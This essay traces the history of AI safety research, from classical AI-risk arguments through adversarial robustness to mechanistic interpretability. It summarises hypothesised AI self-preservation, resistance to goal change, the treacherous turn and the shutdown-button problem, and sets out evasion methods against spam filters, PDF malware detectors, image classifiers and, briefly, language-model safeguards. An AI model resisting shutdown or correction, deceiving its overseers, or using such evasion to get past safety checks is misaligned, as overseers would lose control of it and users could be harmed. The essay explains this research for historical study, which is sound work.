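# AI safety research programs that did not descend from classical AI-risk writing

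## Classical AI-risk writing and the idea of ancestry

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes theoretical work on how very capable machines might behave, experiments on existing neural networks, and proposals for regulation. The field has more than one origin. Part of it grew from a small body of philosophical and mathematical writing, mostly from 2000 to 2015, whose authors argued that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. Other parts look much more like ordinary work in machine learning, computer vision, natural-language processing and computer security, and the researchers who did that work seldom mentioned catastrophe. How much the field owes to each origin matters in practice, because a funder who credits the wrong one may fund the wrong research.

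### What the writing before 2016 contained

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the worry to I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves and would then far surpass human intelligence, which he called an intelligence explosion. The idea remained speculative for decades. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden and colleagues (2023), dates the more rigorous work from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute at first planned to build a safe advanced AI itself, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. The institute later turned its attention to the dangers of AI, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence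 Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. These two institutes and a few independent authors, such as Stephen Omohundro, produced most of what people now call classical AI-risk writing.

The central argument of classical AI-risk writing starts from a claim about goals. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. The thesis is a reply to the hope that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and then do it. It is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are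 possible, not about which ones engineers are likely to build.

The instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper, adds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if it keeps them. Money, energy and computing power help with nearly every goal. Omohundro (2007) had made much the same case in *The Basic AI Drives* and called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom found misleading because it suggests an inner urge.

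Burden and colleagues summarize the argument in a few steps. A jump in AI progress will produce a goal-directed system able to dominate the world. Almost any goal such a system might have would lead it to catastrophe through instrumental convergence, so building it ends in disaster unless its designers are very careful. Later critics challenged each step. Ben Garfinkel, for example, pointed out that most possible arrangements of an airplane's windows leave some open, yet airplanes fly with their windows closed because designers do not choose arrangements at random. For a history of influence, though, the argument's soundness matters less than whether it moved people, which even a weak argument can do.

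Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. The AI need not have planned this from the start. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might give helpful answers for years, until it became capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. If that can happen, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how the system will behave once it is more capable.

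In its technical work, MIRI tried to express such worries mathematically, using idealized agents in place of real programs. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, and they studied an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects less utility from shutting down than from carrying on, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it expects more, it gains by provoking someone to press it. Making the two utilities equal seems to remove both incentives, and Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already explored an AI that does not care whether its overseers destroy it. But Burden and colleagues explain that an indifferent agent has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. None of the proposals met every condition the researchers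 wanted, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, called the problem "wide-open".

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the wider agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A typical problem concerns learning from observation. The standard mathematical theory, due to Ray Solomonoff, treats the learner and its environment as separate things connected by a channel, but a real machine is part of the world it is trying to predict. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the right theory is for such a learner.

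### Why 2016 is the usual dividing line

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated some of these worries as problems in machine learning. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. Their running example was an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owners might be unable to check its work as often as needed (scalable oversight). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or bring to an office the habits it learned in a factory (distributional shift). They wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss such problems, and they proposed experiments.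 This approach suited a preference that Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, noticed while watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Five years later *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark. MIRI made a similar turn, also in 2016, when Taylor and colleagues (2016) drew up an agenda of eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the larger machine-learning community. Dating the change to 2016 is still partly a convention. Burden and colleagues place it a little earlier, soon after *Superintelligence* came out, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, said that machine-learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems.

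### Three programs

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to work correctly on inputs chosen by an opponent. The basic object of study is the adversarial example, an input that someone has slightly altered to make the model fail. For example, faint changes to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers look for the properties of the input that a network represents internally and for groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

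Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, often using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count adversarial robustness, interpretability and evaluation as part of the field. Their place in it was less clear in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), the paper that marks the dividing line, set out five core problems and separately listed six related topics that other researchers were working on. The related topics included security (what an adversary can do to a machine-learning system) and transparency (how people can understand what a complicated system is doing), the forerunners of adversarial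 robustness and interpretability. Evaluation was on neither list, though the paper suggested environments for testing whether an agent explores safely. The lists only hint at where the programs came from, since Amodei and colleagues also expected the related topics to overlap with their own.

### Five heads of ancestry

A program's ancestry is what it took from earlier work. This can include methods, a problem statement, people, money and a motive, and each may come from a different community.

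*Concrete Problems* descends from classical AI-risk writing in some respects but not in others. Its methods came from machine learning, with some help from econometrics on distributional shift. The statement of one problem, reward hacking, had an older source. *Concrete Problems* describes reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, and names wireheading among the topics that MIRI had studied. Most of its authors were machine-learning researchers, but one of them, Paul Christiano, had already written informally about controlling AI. Google Brain supported the work, as did a grant to Christiano from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The authors hoped their work would help against both short-term and long-term risks.

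Each type of ancestry requires different evidence. For methods, the best evidence is a later paper that uses and cites an earlier algorithm, dataset or formal definition. Resemblance is weaker evidence, because two groups can find the same thing independently. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, some researchers in natural-language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. If they are right, some of the similarity between the two fields comes from independent rediscovery rather than inheritance.

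To trace the ancestry of a problem statement, a historian looks for the earliest recognizable version and checks whether later authors knew it. There may be two candidates, as with the problem of side effects. Amodei and colleagues connected it with Armstrong's informal discussion of "low impact agents" in 2012 and with the frame problem, a puzzle about representing knowledge that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. A historian who found only one of these sources could therefore attribute the problem to either classical AI-risk writing or ordinary AI research, depending on the source.

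Evidence of ancestry through people comes from where researchers trained, what they published before they joined a program, and what they say drew them in. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with shaping their decision to enter the field, an influence that a search of their papers for borrowed techniques would miss. Funding is better documented, in acknowledgments, grant databases and payrolls, but a record of who paid for the work does not show that it would have stopped without the payment.

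Motive is the hardest of the five to establish. Researchers state their reasons in the introductions to their papers, but they write these for reviewers. In a year when much of the profession wanted long-term concerns off the agenda, researchers who held such concerns had some reason to keep quiet about them. Those applying to a funder worried about extinction have some reason to profess them. Interviews and private accounts are therefore important evidence of motive, especially where they differ from what the same person published.

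### What counts as AI safety

Any claim about the origins of "AI safety" also depends on what the phrase covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as loss of control. They observe that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often speak and act on a narrower one that concerns catastrophes from future systems. Burden and colleagues explicitly limit their subject to "AI existential safety", the prevention of risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* also uses a narrow definition, which ties the field to the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as general as a person's.

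The choice of definition can settle the historical question before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a security researcher in 2010 studies how spammers get messages past a filter that learns from examples. Under the broad definition this is AI safety work, because it aims to prevent harm and the field grew partly out of computer security. Under the narrow definition it isn't AI safety work until someone applies it to catastrophic risk, and then the motive will almost automatically look as if it came from classical AI-risk writing. The broad definition still depends on the researcher's aim, so someone who discovers a strange failure in an image classifier out of curiosity is not doing AI safety under either definition, however useful the discovery later proves.

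Where one draws the boundary matters much less for methods, because an algorithm's inventor stays the same. Claims about a named program and a named head are therefore easier to test than claims about the field as a whole.

### Counterfactual impact and leverage

Ancestry shows who supplied something, but not how much difference the supplier made. Counterfactual impact is the value of what happened, V, minus the value of what would have happened without a given contribution, V₀. Leverage is that impact divided by the effort or money spent, C, or (V − V₀)/C. Suppose a grant of $1 million pays for a technique that another laboratory would have found two years later. The grant's impact is the value of having the technique two years earlier, which may be large or small, rather than the full value of the technique. Nobody observes V₀, so every numerical model of impact requires an assumption about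 it.

Soares and Fallenstein reasoned this way when they chose their problems. They wanted "uncrowded" ones, which the normal course of AI research might not solve. They thought program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, was crucial to making extremely reliable programs. But they left it out of their agenda, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

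An author who follows that rule will invent few of the methods that mainstream researchers were going to supply anyway. If a safety program's methods have no classical ancestors, the classical writers may have misjudged where progress would come from, or they may have left the work to people who were bound to do it. The same caution applies to mainstream research, because a crowded community can produce nearly all of a method while each member barely changes when it arrives. A person who applied an existing method to a problem its inventors had ignored may have made a large difference without inventing anything, provided that nobody else was about to do the same.

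## Evidence from the papers on adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial robustness began with junk email. Early spam filters were classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples how to sort inputs. They worked well at first, but spammers soon learned to fool them by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that this violated an assumption behind nearly all data mining, that the data do not depend on what the data miner does. They described similar arms races in fraud detection, network intrusion, aerial surveillance and web search, and knew of no systematic approach to the problem.

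### Spam filters

The filter they studied, naive Bayes, in effect scores each word and adds up the scores. In *Wild Patterns*, a keynote talk on the history of the field, Biggio (2025) gave a small example of how to beat such a filter. A message contains "start", worth 2 points, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", worth 1 point each. The total is 6, and the filter blocks anything above zero. A spammer who misspells "start" and "bang" removes 3 points. Adding "campus", worth −4, brings the total to −1, and the message gets through.

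Dalvi and colleagues wanted to find the cheapest set of changes that would have this effect. Changes cost the spammer something, because a message with too many of them no longer sells the product. Suppose that change i costs c_i and lowers the total by s_i, and that the message stands g points above the threshold. The spammer's problem is then to

minimize the sum of the c_i, subject to: the sum of the s_i is at least g.

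Finding the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a spam message past the filter resembles the knapsack problem. It is hard to solve exactly when there are many features, but Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that can approximate the answer as closely as desired. The spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the value of a delivered message. The filter's designer can use this to work out which innocent-looking messages are probably disguised spam and adjust the filter. In experiments on spam, a filter that anticipated the spammer this way could greatly outperform an ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues mostly studied a single move by each player because the full game was usually too hard to solve.

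Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter completely. Their attacker can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that this is often enough to evade a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets past the filter, and the number of messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word is present, even finding out which features matter can be intractable. The attacker can still succeed with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker. Lowd and Meek admitted that solving spammers' problems might seem counterproductive, but they thought that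 nobody could fix classifiers' weaknesses without first finding them. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended their result to a wider family of classifiers.

A group at Berkeley supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Barreno and colleagues published a classification of attacks in 2006, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, restated and enlarged it. It sorts attacks along three axes:

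- **Influence.** A causative attack corrupts the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes or deceives the finished system.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the system, an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information.
- **Specificity.** The attacker may care about a few particular inputs or about any input that works.

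A spammer who misspells "start" is carrying out an exploratory integrity attack, and so is someone who alters a photograph to fool an image classifier. The Berkeley group was more interested in causative attacks, such as sending email full of dictionary words so that a filter later trained on it blocks the victim's legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues called adversarial machine learning "an emerging field of study" two years before anyone published an adversarial example for a deep neural network.

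### Malware and the gradient

Most early attacks targeted linear classifiers, and some researchers came to suspect that more complicated ones would be much harder to fool. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe evidence for this in their review *Wild Patterns*. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack fooled a linear version about half the time, but a nonlinear version on only 0.025% of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov thought that the nonlinear transformation was protecting the detector.

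Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they had presented in 2013 and posted online later, tried an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers. (Šrndić and Laskov were among the authors.) Let g(x) be the classifier's score for a file x, with positive scores meaning "malicious". The attacker looks for an altered file x′ that solves

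minimize g(x′), subject to: d(x′, x) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures how far the altered file is from the original, and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The attacker solves this by gradient descent, which is also the usual method for training neural networks. The gradient of g gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves back within the limit if the step exceeded it, and repeats. Biggio and colleagues had the attacker seek the lowest score within the limit, because a defender could stop an attack that barely crossed the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

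Biggio and colleagues tested their evasion method on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, using keyword counts as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. When the detectors were set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, but only because their scores were nearly flat far from the threshold, which left the attacker no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the altered file toward typical harmless files largely solved that problem. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on just 100 files and attack that instead, with only slightly less success. To illustrate the method visually, the researchers also altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier classified it as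 a 7.

### An accidental discovery in image recognition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple units. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units gave groups of images that looked just as meaningful, which cast doubt on the idea that each unit stands for something in particular. They then examined how a network's answer changes in the immediate neighborhood of an image. For an image x, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for a change r that solves

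minimize the size of r, subject to: f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r within its normal range.

The smallest such changes were almost invisible, although, according to Biggio and Roli, the researchers had expected them to affect the background or the structure of the object in the picture. Across 64 images tested on AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. AlexNet classified every altered image in the printed examples as an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. Digits so noisy that people could hardly read them were still labeled correctly about half the time.

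Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Examples made for the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to the images by about two thirds, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large noise. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not come from memorizing a particular dataset.

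The authors drew the problem from the study of neural networks and compared their method to hard-negative mining, a computer-vision technique that retrains a model on the examples it gets wrong. None of the 13 works they cited is about security.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, much like the rational numbers among the real numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation that also applies to linear models.

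A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has n inputs, its weights have an average absolute value of m, and an attacker may change each input by at most e. To raise the output as much as possible, the attacker adds e to every input with a positive weight and subtracts e from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the output by e times the absolute value of that input's weight, so the total increase is e·m·n. This total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

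A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and e = 0.01, each pixel changes by 1% of the range, which is hard to see. If m = 0.01, an average pixel moves the output by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together move it by 1. If the right answer was ahead by 0.6, the wrong one is now ahead by 0.4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical combined effect of random changes is e·m·√n = 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. This is why a model can classify an image correctly despite heavy static but fail when an attacker makes a faint, carefully chosen change.

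Goodfellow and colleagues argued that although neural networks are not linear, designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. If so, a simple attack designed for linear models should also work on neural networks. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed a slow search. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, a network that normally made under 2% errors misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The explanation also accounts for altered images that fool several models, since models that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights.

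The evidence for the linear theory was good but incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether a simple linear model made the same mistakes as a deep network on examples designed to fool the deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a less linear model and the deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every mistake. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later found that as the permitted changes grew, the damaging ones lined up less and less with the gradient, so the linear theory works best for small changes.

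### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. Szegedy and colleagues tried it mainly to reduce errors on ordinary inputs. On digit recognition, it brought the test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for dropout, the leading technique at the time, but their search for adversarial examples was too slow to be practical on a larger scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used their faster method to generate new examples throughout training and gave them the same weight as ordinary images. The error rate on their adversarial test fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it between 86% and 91%, so the improvement came from choosing the changes deliberately.

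Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its now-standard form. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L for its loss, (x, y) for an image and its correct label, and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Training should solve

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss the most for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss on those changed images as small as possible. In a linear model the inner problem can be solved exactly, because the worst change lowers the correct label's margin by e times the total size of the weights. Suppose that model A has a margin of 1.5 and weights with a total size of 200, while model B has a margin of 0.8 and a total of 50. A has the lower loss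 in ordinary training. If e = 0.01, the worst change lowers A's margin by 2, to −0.5, and B's by 0.5, to 0.3, so B has the lower loss in adversarial training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. To check whether this search missed much worse changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for individual images and found many different bad changes, all with similar losses. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Training on single-step attacks was not enough when the permitted changes were large, because networks learned to resist those attacks but still failed against the longer search.

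"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a network that kept 89.3% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attack the researchers tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, which the paper calls "still far from satisfactory". The researchers wanted a guarantee against a whole class of attacks, and compared it with cryptography, where security proofs assume an opponent with limited computing power. They credited the min-max formula to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics they traced to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onward.

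### The rediscovery argument

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to 2004 and object to the usual history, which starts with Szegedy and colleagues. They argue that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew, including attacks through substitute models, repeated gradient steps, and attacks that aim for high confidence instead of the smallest possible change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still follows the usual history, crediting Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of such perturbations.

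Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter because their review defends the priority of Biggio's own work, but the earlier papers support much of their case. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated evasion as an optimization problem and adapted a classifier to the attacker's best response. By 2013, Biggio and colleagues had used gradients to evade neural networks, used substitute models to craft attacks, and suggested adding attack samples to the training set. Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis had already applied the min-max idea in 2006, when they trained classifiers to withstand the worst-case deletion of features, and Biggio and colleagues cited them for it.

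The security researchers had not shown that a modern image network could fail on a photograph that looks unchanged. Biggio and colleagues did not try to make their altered digit look the same as the original, and when their attack included an extra term, the digit came to resemble a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The paper specifies a linear classifier for this demonstration, although Biggio and Roli describe it as the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against *nonlinear* learning algorithms, and Biggio also called the classifier nonlinear in a 2025 talk. The nonlinear classifiers that the paper did attack were PDF detectors. Its substitute models were of the same type as their targets, while Szegedy and colleagues showed that some examples fool networks of different designs.

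The linear explanation was also partly new. Spam researchers knew that an attacker should target the words with the largest weights, and before 2010 they had proposed spreading the weights more evenly so that a spammer would have to change more words. That helps against an attacker who makes a few large changes. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, inserting ten words shifts the score by only 0.1. But changing every input by 0.01 shifts it by 1, and evening out the weights doesn't prevent this because the shift depends on their total size. Image researchers had to consider this kind of attack, which spam researchers had had little reason to imagine.

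The two communities also designed attacks for different purposes. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce an error, a sensible way to measure how unstable a network is. Biggio and Roli point out that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will alter the input as much as possible. They recommend plotting a system's accuracy against increasingly strong attacks. Such a plot can show that one classifier is more accurate than another on clean data but less accurate under attack.

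"Rediscovery" therefore fairly describes several techniques but not the finding that made the subject famous. The rediscovery also appears to have been independent, since neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cited any earlier work on the security of machine learning. Even in June 2017, the paper by Mądry and colleagues cited recent security research on neural networks but not the papers on spam and PDF files by Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, or Biggio. The link between its methods and optimization theory is better documented than any link to the older security field.

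Biggio and colleagues presented their paper in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs in December of that year, so the gradient-based attack would probably have appeared at about the same time even if one of the groups had not existed. It is harder to say when someone else would have noticed that the best image networks fail on changes people cannot see, the finding that brought large numbers of computer-vision researchers to the problem.

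### Whether the papers cite AI-risk writing

The bibliographies of the four main papers from 2013 to 2017 (by Biggio, Szegedy, Goodfellow and Mądry, each with colleagues) contain 87 entries in total, none of which is classical AI-risk writing. The entries come from machine learning, computer vision, computer security, optimization, statistics and game theory, except for one paper on the visual system of macaques.

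The spam papers could not have drawn on much of that writing, because most of it did not exist yet. Dalvi and colleagues published several years before Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and ten years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Their adversary, like the agents in MIRI's technical papers, chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This resemblance comes from game theory and decision theory, which both groups used, and Dalvi and colleagues say they are adapting classical game theory.

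The problem statements also differ. In classical AI-risk writing the danger comes from the machine, as when an agent keeps people away from its shutdown button. In the papers on robustness it comes from people who try to fool the machine, such as spammers or people who hide viruses in PDFs. A perfectly robust spam filter would not show anyone how to give a powerful system the right goals, and a solution to MIRI's shutdown problem would not have stopped PDF viruses.

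Citations are weaker evidence about motive than about methods, because a researcher who privately worried about superintelligence would have had little reason to cite Bostrom in a paper on handwritten digits. But the stated motives are practical or scientific. Biggio and colleagues wanted reliable malware detection, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition and malware. The acknowledged funders, including the US National Science Foundation and the regional government of Sardinia, were ordinary sponsors of research. The papers' methods and problem statements show fairly clearly that the program grew from computer security and the study of image networks, with no visible contribution from classical AI-risk writing.

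### From images to language models

The min-max formula is not specific to images, so researchers could apply the same idea to other systems. In his talk, Biggio follows it from face recognition and road signs to speech recognition and then to language models. For a language model, the input is a written request instead of an image, the set S contains the permitted changes to the wording, and the wrong label is replaced by an answer that the developers trained the model not to give. As with a spam filter, an attack succeeds if any permitted version of the input gets past the defense.

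Part of the problem became harder to define when research moved from images to language models. An image of a 3 has a correct label, and the size of a change to it is easy to measure. Two requests can differ by one word and mean opposite things, and people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. In a talk, Biggio contrasts the "toy problems" of the image period, which had a clear mathematical formulation, with attacks on language models, which are more realistic but lack a clear definition of security. He attributes this to the lack of a clear definition of alignment, which roughly means behaving as people intend. He also says that progress had remained small after more than 20 years, even on the well-defined problems.

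Safety researchers adopted adversarial robustness as a problem after its main methods existed. In June 2016, two and a half years after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still listed security only as a related topic. The title of a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, combined the vocabularies of the two fields. "Adversarial" and "transferable" were terms from the research on spam and images, while MIRI had used "aligning" in the title of its 2014 agenda. By 2025 Harding and Kirk-Giannini could list adversarial robustness as an ordinary part of AI safety. The adoption thus took place over several years between 2016 and 2025, and the 2023 title suggests that it was well advanced by then.

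A shared word is slight evidence of descent, but here it marks an addition to the problem. Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can search for failures. Spam researchers could leave that decision to the person reading the email, and image researchers to whoever labeled the photographs. For a language model, the decision depends on what the model ought to do for its users and everyone else, a question safety researchers had been asking for other reasons.

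## Evidence from the papers on mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability began with researchers using a network's gradient to generate images of what the network had learned to detect. An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradient can use nearly the same calculation to alter an image until the classifier mislabels it.

### Drawing what a neuron detects

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) started with random noise and adjusted it bit by bit toward what an image classifier treated as a banana. This worked badly until they also required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as in ordinary photographs. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal had introduced the idea of adjusting an image this way in 2009. It reached a wide public through *Inceptionism*, which Google published as a blog post in June 2015, when Olah was an intern there.

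*Inceptionism* (2015) used an image classifier to generate pictures in order to check what it had learned, since training by example leaves its designers unsure. The pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without an arm. Starting from a photograph instead of noise, and strengthening whatever a chosen layer had already detected, turned clouds into birds. Google released the code two weeks later as *DeepDream* (2015), and the pictures became known by that name.

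Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, refined the technique. Let a(x) be the activation of one neuron, meaning the strength of its output, when the network receives the image x. The aim is to

maximize a(x) over all images x,

while the network's weights stay fixed. The procedure is short:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of a(x), which gives the effect of each pixel on the neuron.
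3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises a(x).
4. Return to step 2. Olah and his coauthors did this 2,560 times for each picture.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2p − 3q, where p and q are the brightnesses of two neighboring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient is 2 for p and −3 for q, so every step brightens p and darkens q until p = 1 and q = 0. The result is a white pixel beside a black one, which shows that the neuron responds to an edge.

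On a deep network, simply optimizing an image to activate a neuron gives mostly noise that excites the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* connects this noise with adversarial examples and cites Szegedy and colleagues. The gradient attack on PDF detectors changed an input to lower a score within a distance limit, and feature visualization changes an input to raise an activation without a limit, so it is unsurprising that both find inputs on which the network behaves strangely. Olah and his coauthors shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survived these small changes could build up. They also changed the coordinates in which the steps were taken, which suppressed fine-grained patterns. Most of the remedies they reviewed came from computer-vision work of 2015 and 2016. Ian Goodfellow, whose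 linear theory of adversarial examples had appeared three years earlier, handled the article's peer review.

The older method of collecting the photographs that activate a neuron most is simpler, but photographs contain many things, and some merely appear alongside whatever the neuron detects. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation. But a single optimized image can still mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and also optimized them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the neuron were consistent with this, including one of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur.

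### Circuits

A picture of what a neuron detects does not explain how the network uses that neuron. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined such pictures with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. They multiplied a neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. If a detector for floppy ears has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever", the detector contributes about 1.5.

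At the time, attribution usually meant a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the classification. Olah and his coauthors objected that individual pixels mean little, and they attributed classifications to detected features instead. They acknowledged research suggesting that many attribution methods were unreliable, but they thought this was less of a problem between neighboring layers and for high-level features.

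Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) next tried to explain the detectors themselves. In *Zoom In*, they proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, carefully. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and their evidence for the last one anecdotal. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, small enough that a group might hope to go through all of it. The online journal Distill published the essay and the articles that followed it in 2020 and 2021 as an open collaboration, run through a public chat channel.

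Curve detectors were the researchers' best-studied case. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each one prefers a different orientation. Images optimized to activate the neurons showed curves, and so did the real photographs that strongly activated them. Artificial curves activated each neuron only near its expected orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector's activation gradually faded as the next detector became active.

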